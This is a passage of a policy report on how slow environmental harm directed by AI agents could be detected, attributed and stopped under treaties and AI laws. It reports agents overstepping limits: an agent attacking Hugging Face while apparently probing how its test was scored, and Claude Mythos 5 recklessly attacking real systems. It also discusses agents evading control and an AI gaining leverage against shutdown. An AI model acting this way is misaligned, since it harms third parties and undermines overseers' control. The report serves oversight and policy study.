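Without OpenAI's cooperation, Hugging Face might still know only that some AI agent had attacked it. The investigators in the factory example would have less to go on, because a supplier's inbox contains much less evidence of how a customer thinks than a log of 17,000 events does. Polite, prompt emails at all hours would suggest an AI system, but many people now use AI to write their emails. A court might be able to compel the AI provider to hand over its data, if investigators knew which provider to ask.

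If the front company ran a downloaded model on its own computers, there might be no provider to ask. Investigators could seize the computers, but the firm or the agent might have deleted the logs. They could give the same model similar instructions and see whether it placed similar orders. If it did, that would show that the model was capable of this behaviour, but not that it had made these purchases. The bank and the factory would still have their records, so investigators could identify the firm without learning who or what had made its decisions.

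The director would also have a reason to lie. He could produce a log in which the agent appeared to act alone if blaming the software might reduce his sentence, or say that he had made every decision himself if he wanted to protect the system. In either case, the firm's log would be weak evidence unless it matched a copy kept by the model provider or another outsider.

### Causing, directing and intending

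A party causes a release if the release would not have happened without it. It directs the release if it chooses the action and gets others to carry it out. It intends the harm if harming people is its aim or a means to its aim. In the example, the factory helped to cause the release, but only the agent directed it. The agent's intention is unknown. It might have wanted to damage the climate, or it might have been trying to meet a sales target and treated the escaping gas as unimportant. Air measurements and production records can help show who caused the release, while messages and instructions can help show who directed it. Showing intention requires evidence about why the agent made its choices.

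Anthropic's assessment shows how easily investigators can get intention wrong. In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

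Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments that nobody could perform on a human suspect. Its researchers restarted the model Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and observed its behaviour. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. They did not find that it had any goal beyond its assigned task.

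Experiments like these require the model as well as its logs. From the agents' recorded reasoning in the Hugging Face attack, METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. That is probably right, since hundreds of agents wrote about it at length. But METR could not test this judgment on the model that did most of the work in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

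Stopping a release usually doesn't require knowing who is responsible. A government can close a valve, cancel a licence or freeze a bank account without knowing whether a person or an AI system placed the order. CFC-11 emissions fell even though nobody had publicly established who organised the production. Waiting to prove that an AI system was involved before acting would let more gas escape.

Closing the factory and prosecuting one director may not prevent a repeat. If the agent is still running, it can order from another factory through another firm. Copies of the same model may also be making purchases for thousands of other companies, and could make the same choice under similar instructions. The provider would have to find out what made the model act this way, and then change the model or restrict what it can do.

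METR has called for this kind of inquiry into AI incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In a test that recreated the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. A provider that could not explain its model's purchases might therefore have to stop the model from buying any chemicals while looking for the reason.

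## How much warning is enough

Finding out who or what ordered a release takes time, and so does stopping it. A warning comes in time only if all the delays together are shorter than the time before serious harm becomes unavoidable:

d + a + r + i < T

Here d is the time from the start of the release to its detection, a is the further time before investigators attribute the change well enough for somebody to act, and r is the time people then need to stop the release. Because the planetary system has inertia, the change keeps growing for a time i after the release stops. T is the time an unchecked release would take to bring the change to a level that does serious and lasting harm.

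Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) use a shorter version of this test in *Climate tipping points*. They consider control lost when the time needed to react to an alert exceeds the time left to intervene. In the terms above, this is when a + r + i is greater than T − d.

Adding up the delays can overstate the total, because people may act before investigators have finished. In the CFC-11 case, campaigners published evidence from undercover factory visits months after the first scientific study, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case*. By then scientists had linked part of the rise to East Asia but had not yet traced it to eastern China.

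When instruments are stable and noise fades quickly, a slower release takes longer to detect, but the time before it does serious harm grows even more, so there is more time to respond. If serious harm begins at 4 units in the earlier example of a trend in noisy data, a release of 0.125 units a year takes 13 years to detect and 32 to do that harm, which leaves 19 years to respond. At 0.25 units a year, detection takes 8 years and harm takes 16, which leaves 8 years. At 2 units a year, detection and harm both take 2 years, which leaves no time.

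### Four cases on the same terms

The table applies the test to two real gases, a covert SAI project, and the RAND team's extinction scenario. In Scientific American, Vermeer puts the amount of gas in that scenario at "a few hundred megatons" but doesn't give the length of the release, so the table's 300 million tonnes and 20 years are assumptions.

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 | Covert SAI, 2 million tonnes a year | RAND gas, 300 million tonnes over 20 years |
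|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect (d) | 5 years (measured) | About 3 years (measured) | Up to 2 years (modelled) | Under 1 year, if stations measure the gas (assumed) |
| Attribute (a) | 1 year, to a region (measured) | Incomplete after 11 years (measured) | 1 year (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) |
| Act (r) | About 1 year, overlapping with attribution (measured) | Incomplete after 11 years (measured) | 1 year (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) |
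| Inertia (i) | Several years (modelled) | Included in T | None, since the layer starts to thin at once (modelled) | Included in T |
| Serious harm (T) | 77 years (assumed) | No date from this gas alone (modelled) | 10 years (assumed) | 2 to 20 years (assumed) |

For HFC-23 and the RAND gas, T is the time until the air holds enough gas to do serious harm. The worst effects would come later because the oceans take decades to warm fully, but once the air holds that much gas, stopping the release could no longer prevent them.

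The CFC-11 case passes easily. The 77-year deadline is how long the extra emissions would have taken to reach a million tonnes, which would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about three years. That threshold is arbitrary, but even a quarter of a million tonnes would have taken 19 years. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the actual episode will reduce average global ozone by at most 0.1 percent.

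Emissions of HFC-23 have exceeded what countries report since 2015. The earliest study of the excess that Montzka and colleagues cite dates from 2018, but emissions are still far above reported levels. The harm is limited mainly because the release is small. All the HFC-23 now in the air causes a forcing of 0.0071 watts per square metre. If the unexplained emissions continued indefinitely, the forcing from the gas they added would level off at about 0.04 watts per square metre, between 1 and 2 percent of the forcing greenhouse gases have added so far.

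Whether the RAND gas could be stopped in time depends on what counts as serious harm. If only extinction counts, people have most of the 20 years to stop the release. But a tenth of the gas would be in the air after two years. If that were enough to ruin harvests, a response as fast as the one to CFC-11 could prevent extinction but would come too late to prevent one of the worst disasters in history.

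### What stopping a release can undo

A layer of reflective particles clears within one to three years of the last injection. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the concentration of CFC-11 to fall by about 2 percent a year once emissions are negligible, so a 95 percent drop would take 130 to 200 years. Vermeer's gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. If a gas had a lifetime of 500 years, 82 percent of it would still be trapping heat a century after the release stopped.

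When investigators find the source of a gas, some of it may not have escaped yet. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate that eastern China secretly produced about 118,000 tonnes of CFC-11 between 2013 and 2018, and that about 75,000 tonnes of it, nearly two-thirds, was still in foam and other products in 2019. That gas is hard to recover, but it is the only part that anyone can still keep out of the air.

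If people discovered a powerful greenhouse gas too late, governments might try to mask its warming with stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). This could work quickly, but they would have to replace the particles every year or so for as long as the gas remained, possibly for centuries. Any long interruption would bring back the warming.

### When stopping is the danger

Most pollution is best stopped as soon as possible, but suddenly stopping a large SAI programme could do more harm than letting it run, because the warming it had masked would return rapidly. This rapid return is called termination shock. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of this risk, calls the masked warming "ecological debt".

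The model assumes that damage grows faster than the debt. If it grew with the square of the debt, for example, masking half as much warming would reduce the damage to a quarter. The model also assumes that the chance of a sudden stop is the same every year. If that chance were 1 percent, the chance of a stop within 50 years would be about 39 percent. The assumption that nobody ever restarts the programme is too pessimistic for short interruptions.

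Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, describe a buffer of several months after the injections stop, during which restarting them would prevent the shock. Yahav and colleagues give a longer window of about a year before surface temperatures respond. Most of them work for an SAI company, so governments would do better to plan for the shorter period.

Some interruptions could last longer than either estimate. Tang and Kemp consider a solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, which today would probably cause widespread electrical failures for months and possibly years. After a major volcanic eruption, the operator might instead have to scale back the injections within weeks to avoid too much cooling. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments would agree on the adjustments fast enough. This is a good reason to give the job to an AI system, but doing so would also make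 the programme more dependent on that system.

If the AI system then departed from its instructions, the right response would depend on how much warming the particles were masking. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) states that, in general, the more forcing a programme offsets, the more dangerous a sudden stop becomes. An estimated 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year would cool the Earth by 1°C, so a covert project releasing 2 million tonnes a year would mask about 0.1 to 0.25°C of warming. Governments could probably shut down a project of that size at once and do so safely, which is part of why early detection is valuable.

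If a programme masked 2°C of warming, governments would have to remove the AI system but keep the aircraft flying, then reduce the injections over many years. They could do this only if people, or another system, were ready to take over within months. Yahav and colleagues suggest keeping reserves for interruptions. Without such reserves, the AI system would have a great deal of leverage, because nobody could switch it off without losing the cooling.

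### The argument from scale

The most reassuring argument about slow environmental interventions is that anything large enough to harm the planet is too large to hide. It has four premises:

1. Planetary harm takes planetary quantities of material.
2. Such quantities show up in the air, in energy use and in supply chains before they do the harm.
3. The monitors work, and people believe them.
4. Somebody able to stop the release does so.

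If all four premises are true, people will catch an intervention in time. The RAND team accepted part of this reasoning when it listed concealment among the things an AI would need. But each premise is open to objection, some more than others.

The climate may be close to thresholds where a small push has a large effect. Lenton and colleagues warn that 1.5°C of warming could doom the Greenland ice sheet, and that crossing one threshold can raise the risk of crossing others. They cite a study of 30 kinds of abrupt environmental change that found such links in 45 percent of the possible pairs.

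But a small push near a threshold mostly changes when the climate crosses it. In 2019, Lenton and colleagues put the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C at about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the world was emitting just over 40 billion a year. An actor that secretly added 1 percent to those emissions, or 400 million tonnes a year, would have used up the budget only about six weeks early, and everyone else's emissions would have done nearly all the damage.

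Damaging the ozone layer takes far less material than overheating the planet, but the amount is still large. World emissions of CFC-11 reached about 350,000 tonnes a year in 1974 and again in 1987, roughly 27 times the later unexplained rise. CFC-11 was also only one of several gases responsible. Harming a single region might take less material, so the premise is weaker for regional harm.

**Traces in the air, energy use and supply chains.** Spread evenly over 20 years, 300 million tonnes of gas is 15 million tonnes a year. The table compares this with amounts that scientists have measured or countries have reported:

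| Amount | Tonnes a year | RAND gas as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained rise in CFC-11 emissions | 13,000 | About 1,150 |
| CFC-11 emissions at their peak | 350,000 | About 43 |
| Reported world production of HCFC-22, 2023 | 1.18 million | About 13 |

The concentration of a gas with the same molecular weight as CFC-11 would rise by about 600 parts per trillion a year. In less than five months, the air would contain more of it than it now does of CFC-11. Any station that measured the gas would detect it almost immediately.

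An actor might store the gas and release it later. But if even 1 percent of each year's production leaked, emissions would be 150,000 tonnes a year, more than ten times the CFC-11 anomaly. The full stockpile would also be hard to overlook, since it would fill 120,000 Olympic swimming pools if the liquefied gas were about as dense as water.

These comparisons use mass, which is only a rough guide to forcing because a tonne of one gas can cause much more warming than a tonne of another. A gas twice as powerful as Vermeer assumed would do the same harm with half the tonnage, but that would still be more than 500 times the CFC-11 anomaly. The gas would have to be over 1,000 times as powerful as Vermeer assumed to bring the release down to the anomaly's size. Vermeer already assumed gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

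Whether anyone is measuring the gas matters more. Scientists track only a small share of the substances on the ozone assessment's list, and an enormous rise in an unmeasured gas could go unnoticed until somebody screened for unknown compounds. Purchases, shipments and fuel use would still leave records, but these are weaker evidence. For example, a high electricity bill shows that a factory is busy but not what it makes.

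A chemical industry of this size might not look suspicious either. Its output of 15 million tonnes a year would equal at most about 5 percent of the world's plastic production. Nobody could quietly build such an industry today, but if AI systems ran a much larger economy, people might see the new plants and assume they had an ordinary purpose.

A stockpile is the most serious problem for this premise. An actor who had built one up could release it faster than anyone could respond, and no one could retrieve a gas that lasts for centuries. Even precise measurements would come too late if they were made after the release. Warning would have to come from leaks and supply records during the years of production, and people would have to treat those clues as urgent while the concentration in the air was still harmless.

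**Working monitors that people believe.** An AI system might falsify measurements, but several independent groups monitor the best-known gases. Montzka and colleagues compare the AGAGE ground stations with a satellite instrument that has measured HFC-23 since 2004. Between 2012 and 2024, the satellite measurements of the gas rose by an average of 1.03 parts per trillion a year in the upper troposphere over the tropics and subtropics, and the ground measurements rose by 1.07. The same satellite instrument recorded the slower decline in CFC-11, as did an instrument in the Swiss Alps that measures how the gas absorbs sunlight. Hiding either change would have required altering all these records consistently, as well as NOAA's.

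Budget cuts are a more ordinary threat. If governments close monitoring stations, an AI-directed actor would not need to falsify their data. The premise still holds well, though, for gases that several networks measure.

However, accurate measurements do not guarantee a response. The treaty's scientists accept that the gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions is real, but it has not closed.

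The CFC-11 case is the best evidence for the premise that somebody can stop the release and will do so. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports in *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions* that more than 85 percent of the Chinese foam companies it surveyed confirmed using the gas. China's government then introduced nationwide measures to improve monitoring and enforcement. Emissions fell, although the agency complains that the official enforcement data did not explain how large they had been.

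HFC-23 is evidence against it. Environmental Health News' *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* points to vague treaty language and weak enforcement. Factories can burn the gas, so technology is not the obstacle. In 2010 and 2011 they destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes a year, mostly in China, under a United Nations scheme that helped arrange the destruction and verified it. Reported emissions in those years agreed well with measurements of the air.

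Governments might respond much faster to a release 1,000 times as large, especially if it had no benefits and an obvious culprit. But carbon dioxide emissions are larger still and their sources are well known, and Lenton and colleagues wrote in 2019 that reaching net zero would take 30 years at best. They thought the time left to avoid crossing some thresholds might already have shrunk towards zero.

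### When everyone can see the harm

If AI-run firms damage the environment as a by-product of ordinary business, the argument from scale fails at its last step. The quantities are planetary, the factories and solar panels are in plain view, and the owners are known. The delays for detection and attribution are therefore close to zero, and the test reduces to r + i < T. Whether it is met depends on how long people take to act, and they may lack the will or the power.

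Deforestation in the Amazon shows that people can lack the will to act on a warning. Lenton and colleagues report that about 17 percent of the forest has been lost since 1970, and that estimates of the point at which the rest would start to collapse range from 20 to 40 percent. The rate of clearing varies with government policy, so people have some control over it, but they have let losses come close to the lower estimate because clearing land is profitable. An economy run by AI could be far more profitable, and voters who lived on its profits might tolerate a lot of pollution.

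A lack of power would be worse, because greater alarm could not then shorten r. If people lose control of the machines before the serious harm begins, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the deadline for a response is the day they lose control.

The two problems can reinforce each other. If machine-run firms supplied most of the food, electricity and medicine, closing them would hurt people immediately, while the pollution would do most of its harm later. Governments would face something like termination shock. They would have to build replacements before shutting the firms down, and this would take longer the more they depended on the firms.

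Instruments that measure the air would give people little warning of this. A government could learn more by ordering a few machine-run plants to close for a week and timing how long it took to shut them down. If that took months, because of lawsuits, shortages or software that failed to carry out the order, the government would have measured r while it might still be able to reduce it.

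## What treaties and AI laws require once an alarm is raised

A government can decide when to shut down a plant on its own territory. If the source of a release is abroad, the response depends on what the other country has promised and who may hold it accountable. Four international arrangements show how much this varies. The Montreal Protocol controls a list of gases. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The 1977 ENMOD convention bans hostile changes to the environment.

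| | What it counts | Who measures | Who may raise an alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production and use of listed gases | Each country reports its own figures | Any member, the treaty's secretariat, or the country at fault | A committee studies the case and the members decide |
| Test-ban treaty | Nuclear explosions | More than 300 stations | Any signatory, since all receive the data | Nothing binding, because the treaty is not in force |
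| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material that countries declare | Countries' own accounts, which inspectors check | The agency's inspectors | The agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council |
| ENMOD | Nothing | Nobody | Any member | Experts look for facts, or the Security Council may investigate |

ENMOD comes closest to describing a covert environmental attack, but it provides no means of detecting one.

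### How a complaint moves through the Montreal Protocol

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the Montreal Protocol's procedure for non-compliance. A member that doubts another's compliance writes to the Secretariat with supporting information. The Secretariat has two weeks to forward the letter to the accused country, which then has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. The case must go to the Implementation Committee within six months of the original letter. The committee has ten member countries and normally meets twice a year. It looks for the facts and possible causes, then sends a recommended response to the yearly meeting of all members.

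These deadlines can delay a decision until 18 months after a complaint. If a complaint arrived in mid-May and took the full six months to reach the committee, it would miss that year's meeting in early November, and the members could not decide on it until the following November. At the rate of the CFC-11 rise, about another 20,000 tonnes would escape in that time.

Scientists cannot file a complaint, but they can report their findings to the Secretariat. It can question a country about a possible breach that the Secretariat learns of while preparing its reports. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A government that was protecting a factory, or did not want to know what the factory was doing, could decline to do so.

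The procedure is meant to end in an "amicable solution", and most of its tools are mild. The *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991), which legal experts drew up for the UN Environment Programme, starts with technical and financial help, then moves to cautions, and then to suspending a country's rights and privileges under the treaty. The treaty has stronger incentives outside this procedure. Yahav and colleagues point out that members restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries that have not joined, and that the Multilateral Fund pays for much of the switch away from these substances in developing countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, nearly half of the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 is money left over from earlier years.

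The procedure works best on problems that appear in a country's own accounts. In 2025 Israel reported exceeding its 2024 limit on HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. The limit was 1.6 tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each gas can destroy. The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* shows that the committee noted Israel's explanation and the plan the country was preparing. The procedure can deal with an admitted excess of a few weighted tonnes, but thousands of tonnes of HFC-23 remain in dispute. A member could cite the air measurements from eastern China to challenge China's reported figure, but the procedure has no rule on how much weight to give estimates based on air measurements when they conflict with a government's own accounts.

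The treaty also covers only the gases on its list. If scientists found a dangerous gas that was not listed, making it would not break the treaty until members amended the treaty to cover it. Individual countries could ban the gas sooner, but the treaty would not require them to. Members adopted the most recent amendment, which added HFCs, in October 2016, and it came into force in January 2019.

The Environmental Investigation Agency writes in *An urgent need to reduce emissions* that the illegal CFC-11 production it exposed revealed major gaps in how the Montreal Protocol monitors and verifies compliance. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree even on additional tools for countries to use voluntarily. A year earlier, a dispute over one region's nomination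 to the Implementation Committee had held up the whole meeting, according to IISD.

### What the nuclear agreements do better

Countries that host the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations run them to common standards. The raw data go automatically to a centre in Vienna, which passes them to every signatory, so the network does not depend on what governments report. Yahav and colleagues report that it identified all six North Korean nuclear tests, and they consider it the closest existing model for a system to monitor the stratosphere.

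Automatic sharing would also help with slow changes. In 1984, it would have given the NASA team the Halley readings that could have confirmed the ozone hole. But a slow release lacks the sharp signal and known timing of a nuclear explosion, so it has to be distinguished from years of natural variation. Copying the network would shorten the delays people cause, but not the time needed to make that distinction statistically.

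Thirty years after countries adopted the nuclear test ban treaty, it is still not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspected tests, but nobody can demand one until it takes effect. Its monitoring stations were built anyway, and they work. A monitoring network can evidently be built before a treaty is binding, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund more air sampling before governments agree on what to do with the results.

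The IAEA has more access than the Montreal Protocol's committee. It tracks declared material with identifying numbers, seals and routine inspections, and Yahav and colleagues judge that this generally catches diversion. It has been less successful at detecting undeclared activity, mainly because governments have kept inspectors out of suspect sites. A factory supplying an AI-directed actor would probably be an undeclared site, or a declared one with an undeclared customer.

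Yahav and colleagues argue that monitoring the stratosphere could avoid the IAEA's weakness, since particles leave the site and anyone can sample them. That is true for detection, but to find out who ordered the particles, inspectors would still have to enter the factory or obtain its records, and a government could refuse them just as it can refuse nuclear inspectors.

### The ban on environmental warfare

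ENMOD's full text is in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (1977). Members promise not to use techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes as a means of destroying, damaging or injuring another member, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded what they meant by these words:

- Widespread effects cover several hundred square kilometres, so a square 20 kilometres on a side would be large enough.
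- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or about a season.
- Severe effects seriously disrupt or harm human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets.

An environmental change meets ENMOD's threshold if its effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. A later treaty on the conduct of war, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires all three. ENMOD's negotiators also listed changes in climate patterns and in the ozone layer among the effects they had in mind. Almost any slow environmental intervention that scientists could detect would therefore be big enough to meet ENMOD's threshold.

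The requirement of hostility is much harder to meet. Machine-run firms that ruined farmland in the course of business would have no hostile purpose. An approved cooling project that went wrong would not qualify either, because the convention expressly excludes peaceful uses from its ban. A covert release could be hostile, but the convention's main promise binds only states. If an AI agent had a trading firm secretly release a gas, somebody would have to show that a state was behind it. Even if an agent could count as hostile, the evidence for its purpose would be in its logs and instructions, which may no longer exist.

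Each member state agrees to prohibit and prevent violations by others anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this to mean that members should pass criminal laws, including laws that apply to acts abroad (*1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, 2026). In a country with such laws, a prosecutor might be able to charge the trading firm's director, provided the director knew of a hostile plan.

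A member that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts, which the UN Secretary-General must convene within a month. Any member may appoint an expert. The committee can request information but cannot compel anyone to provide it, and its members don't vote on matters of substance. Its summary must include all the views presented, so a report on a disputed release could contain both the accusation and the denial without a finding on which is correct.

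The other route is a complaint to the Security Council. The complaining state has to supply its own evidence, and any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Small countries without research aircraft or satellites would depend on a richer neighbour or on published science for that evidence.

Members have shown little interest in improving any of this. They have held two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes, according to the ICRC.

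### Solar geoengineering in 2026

RAND's *Manipulating the Climate* (2021) found that no international agreement or enforcement mechanism dealt directly with geoengineering, and recommended agreements with clear sanctions. Governments have still not negotiated a treaty on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). The nearest thing is a 2010 decision in which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. Small studies in a controlled setting are exempt. The decision is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention.

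Switzerland proposed resolutions on solar radiation modification at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024 but withdrew both when countries could not agree. The assembly's seventh session, in December 2025, had no formal resolution on the subject to negotiate. The *Solar Radiation Modification Governance Brief for UNEA-7*, from the advocacy group DSG, recommended expert discussions and training instead, because countries were so unevenly prepared. The Montreal Protocol's members have gone a little further, at least on the science. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists a decision they took on stratospheric aerosol injection in 2023.

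Several bodies took positions in 2026, none of which binds anyone:

- In April the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026). It also reports that Stardust, the company developing solid particles, published a voluntary code for its own research.
- In May the UN Environment Programme published a working paper whose title says that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering "as a viable climate solution". SRM360, an information site on the subject, notes that such papers are preliminary and less definitive than full assessments.
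- In November a group of legal, social and natural scientists argued that existing international law already points to a commitment not to develop the technology at all.

The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises the scientists' November argument, which starts from the duty of care that states owe one another. Precaution ordinarily means restricting an activity until there is evidence that its risks are acceptable. The scientists say that only full-scale deployment of solar geoengineering could provide that evidence, and that deployment would impose those same risks. They would therefore rule out development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but leave ordinary research on the atmosphere and climate unrestricted.

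In *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, legal scholars Hester and Segall (2026) take nearly the opposite view and call for US states to issue permits for outdoor releases. They argue that a government that bans all such releases gives up the chance to require monitoring and reports from the people whose work most needs watching.

Under a ban, investigators would only have to prove a deliberate release to establish a violation, which made CFC-11 a simpler case than HFC-23. Under a permit system, they would have to show that somebody had released more than the permitted amount, but they would also have a register of known operators. A covert actor would not apply for a permit, so the register would help mainly by letting investigators rule those operators out.

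The United States already has a register of weather modification, but it works badly. A law from the early 1970s requires anyone who carries out weather modification to notify NOAA. *Weather Modification* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes solar geoengineering as well as cloud seeding in that category. NOAA cannot permit, restrict or prohibit these activities. Hester and Segall cite GAO's estimate that 78 percent of initial reports contained at least one error. The Invading Sea, an environmental news site, reports that the forms have hardly changed since 1974 and that NOAA officials told GAO they do not look for unreported activity.

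NOAA accepted all of GAO's recommendations, according to the House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Request NOAA Briefing on Marine Cloud Brightening and Geoengineering Oversight*. Better forms would help only with honest operators. Yahav and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the UN's register of space objects, where states file late, describe functions vaguely and say little about military payloads, with no independent measurements to correct them. NOAA has balloons and an aircraft that it could use to check its register against measurements of the atmosphere, although its reporting office and its stratosphere scientists do different jobs.

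State legislatures have been more active than Congress. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 that would ban solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. By mid-2026, Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana had enacted bans. Most such bills fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* counts 70 in one legislative session, only one of which became law.

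Florida made some geoengineering a felony with fines of up to $100,000, required public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry the equipment, and opened a website where anyone could report suspicious activity in the sky. Hester and Segall write that the law has produced no documented violations. They oppose such laws, so they have a reason to stress this, but one would also expect no violations if nobody in the state was doing geoengineering. About a tenth of Americans believe that ordinary aircraft trails contain toxic chemicals, so a reporting system that starts with what people see from the ground will mostly collect sightings of those trails, which somebody has to sort through.

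### What AI laws say about the environment

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require the harm to be sudden, so damage that built up over ten years could count if somebody could connect it to the system.

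Two groups have to report such incidents. The first is providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring, policing, and safety components in electricity or water supply, but not a program that buys chemicals for a trading firm. The second is developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk. They have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, so an order placed through one of their models could fall under the act even if the purchasing program does not.

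Timing is a problem for both groups. A high-risk provider has to report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. Fifteen days is much shorter than the months involved under the Montreal Protocol, but the reporting period starts only when someone at a company knows that something has happened. A model developer that read in the news about rising levels of a gas would have no reason to connect them to its own customers, so the period might never start.

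The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The environment appears only in a longer list of other risks to consider. Loss of control would cover an agent that escaped supervision and then polluted, but it would fit poorly if the agent stayed under supervision and its supervisors never checked where the gas went.

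California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The law does not specify how long an incident can last. A court might treat an agent's decision to release a gas as the incident and everything that followed as its result. But most people would take an incident to mean an event on a particular date, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue for that reading.

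Even the generous reading runs into two other conditions. The harm has to come from one of three kinds of conduct:

1. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

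An agent that set out to kill people might fit the second description, and one that hid its orders from its user might fit the third. An agent that bought a legal gas to meet a sales target would probably fit none of them. The kind of harm also matters. The trillions of dollars in heat losses that Callahan and Mankin estimated are lost income, which is not property damage. Extra deaths from skin cancer would count, but doctors could rarely say which patients would have been healthy under a thicker ozone layer.

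A separate provision of SB 53 could be more useful. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, with no threshold of 50 people. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state's emergency office, so an atmospheric scientist who suspected an AI system could file a report there. However, the air sample would not give the scientist a reason to suspect one.

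Developers' own safety frameworks add little to what treaties and AI laws require. The versions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 focused on abilities such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research, and none had a category for environmental harm. But OpenAI's listed long-range autonomy as a subject for further study, and an agent would need that ability to run a front company for years. A framework built around abilities could therefore catch a dangerous agent before release even if nobody had considered harm to the atmosphere. It would be less likely to catch a model that made purchases without accounting for their effects on the air.

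### Two sets of rules with nothing between them

Suppose the trading firm from the earlier example buys its gas for five years before scientists notice the rise, and they take another year to trace it to one region. A member of the Montreal Protocol complains, and the country concerned looks for the factory. All this time, the company that provides the firm's AI model may have had evidence of the orders, but nobody has told it that they matter, so it has no incident to report. By the time investigators reach the firm and ask which model it used, most of the early prompts will be gone.

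None of the institutions that administer these treaties and AI laws is responsible for asking whether an AI system caused an unexplained environmental change. The AI laws take effect once somebody links a harm to a model, but atmospheric scientists hold the evidence of harm, and neither the EU act nor SB 53 requires the officials who receive AI incident reports to consult those scientists. The environmental procedures focus on gases, factories and states, and give investigators no particular reason to ask about a customer's software. The Montreal Protocol's procedure does not mention AI.

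The treaties bind states rather than firms or machines. This matters less than it might seem, because governments enforce treaties through their own laws, and a ban on making CFC-11 applies to a factory whether its customer is a person or an AI agent. Enforcement is weak where a government cannot or will not investigate, but that would be just as true of a release planned by people.

The main argument against creating a new regime for AI-directed releases is that existing environmental law applies no matter who acts. A special treaty would take years to negotiate and might never enter into force, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still has not. It would also address something that has never happened, while unexplained emissions from ordinary factories continue.

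The argument is even stronger for monitoring. The stations that would detect an AI-directed release also track the ozone layer, the climate and illegal production, so they are worth having even if no AI system ever pollutes anything. General monitoring also has more political support, and few governments would prefer to pay for a separate network to look for rogue AI systems. Pardikar (2026), in *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31*, reports that negotiators at November's UN climate conference agreed on the need to maintain and expand climate monitoring, which gaps in American funding threaten. They agreed on this even though the conference failed to adopt its main decision.

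Yahav and colleagues offer some historical support for starting with measurement. Spy satellites existed before the arms control treaties that came to rely on them, and radio monitoring was used to manage interference before it became part of formal regulation. Stardust has a commercial interest in these examples, but they are sound.

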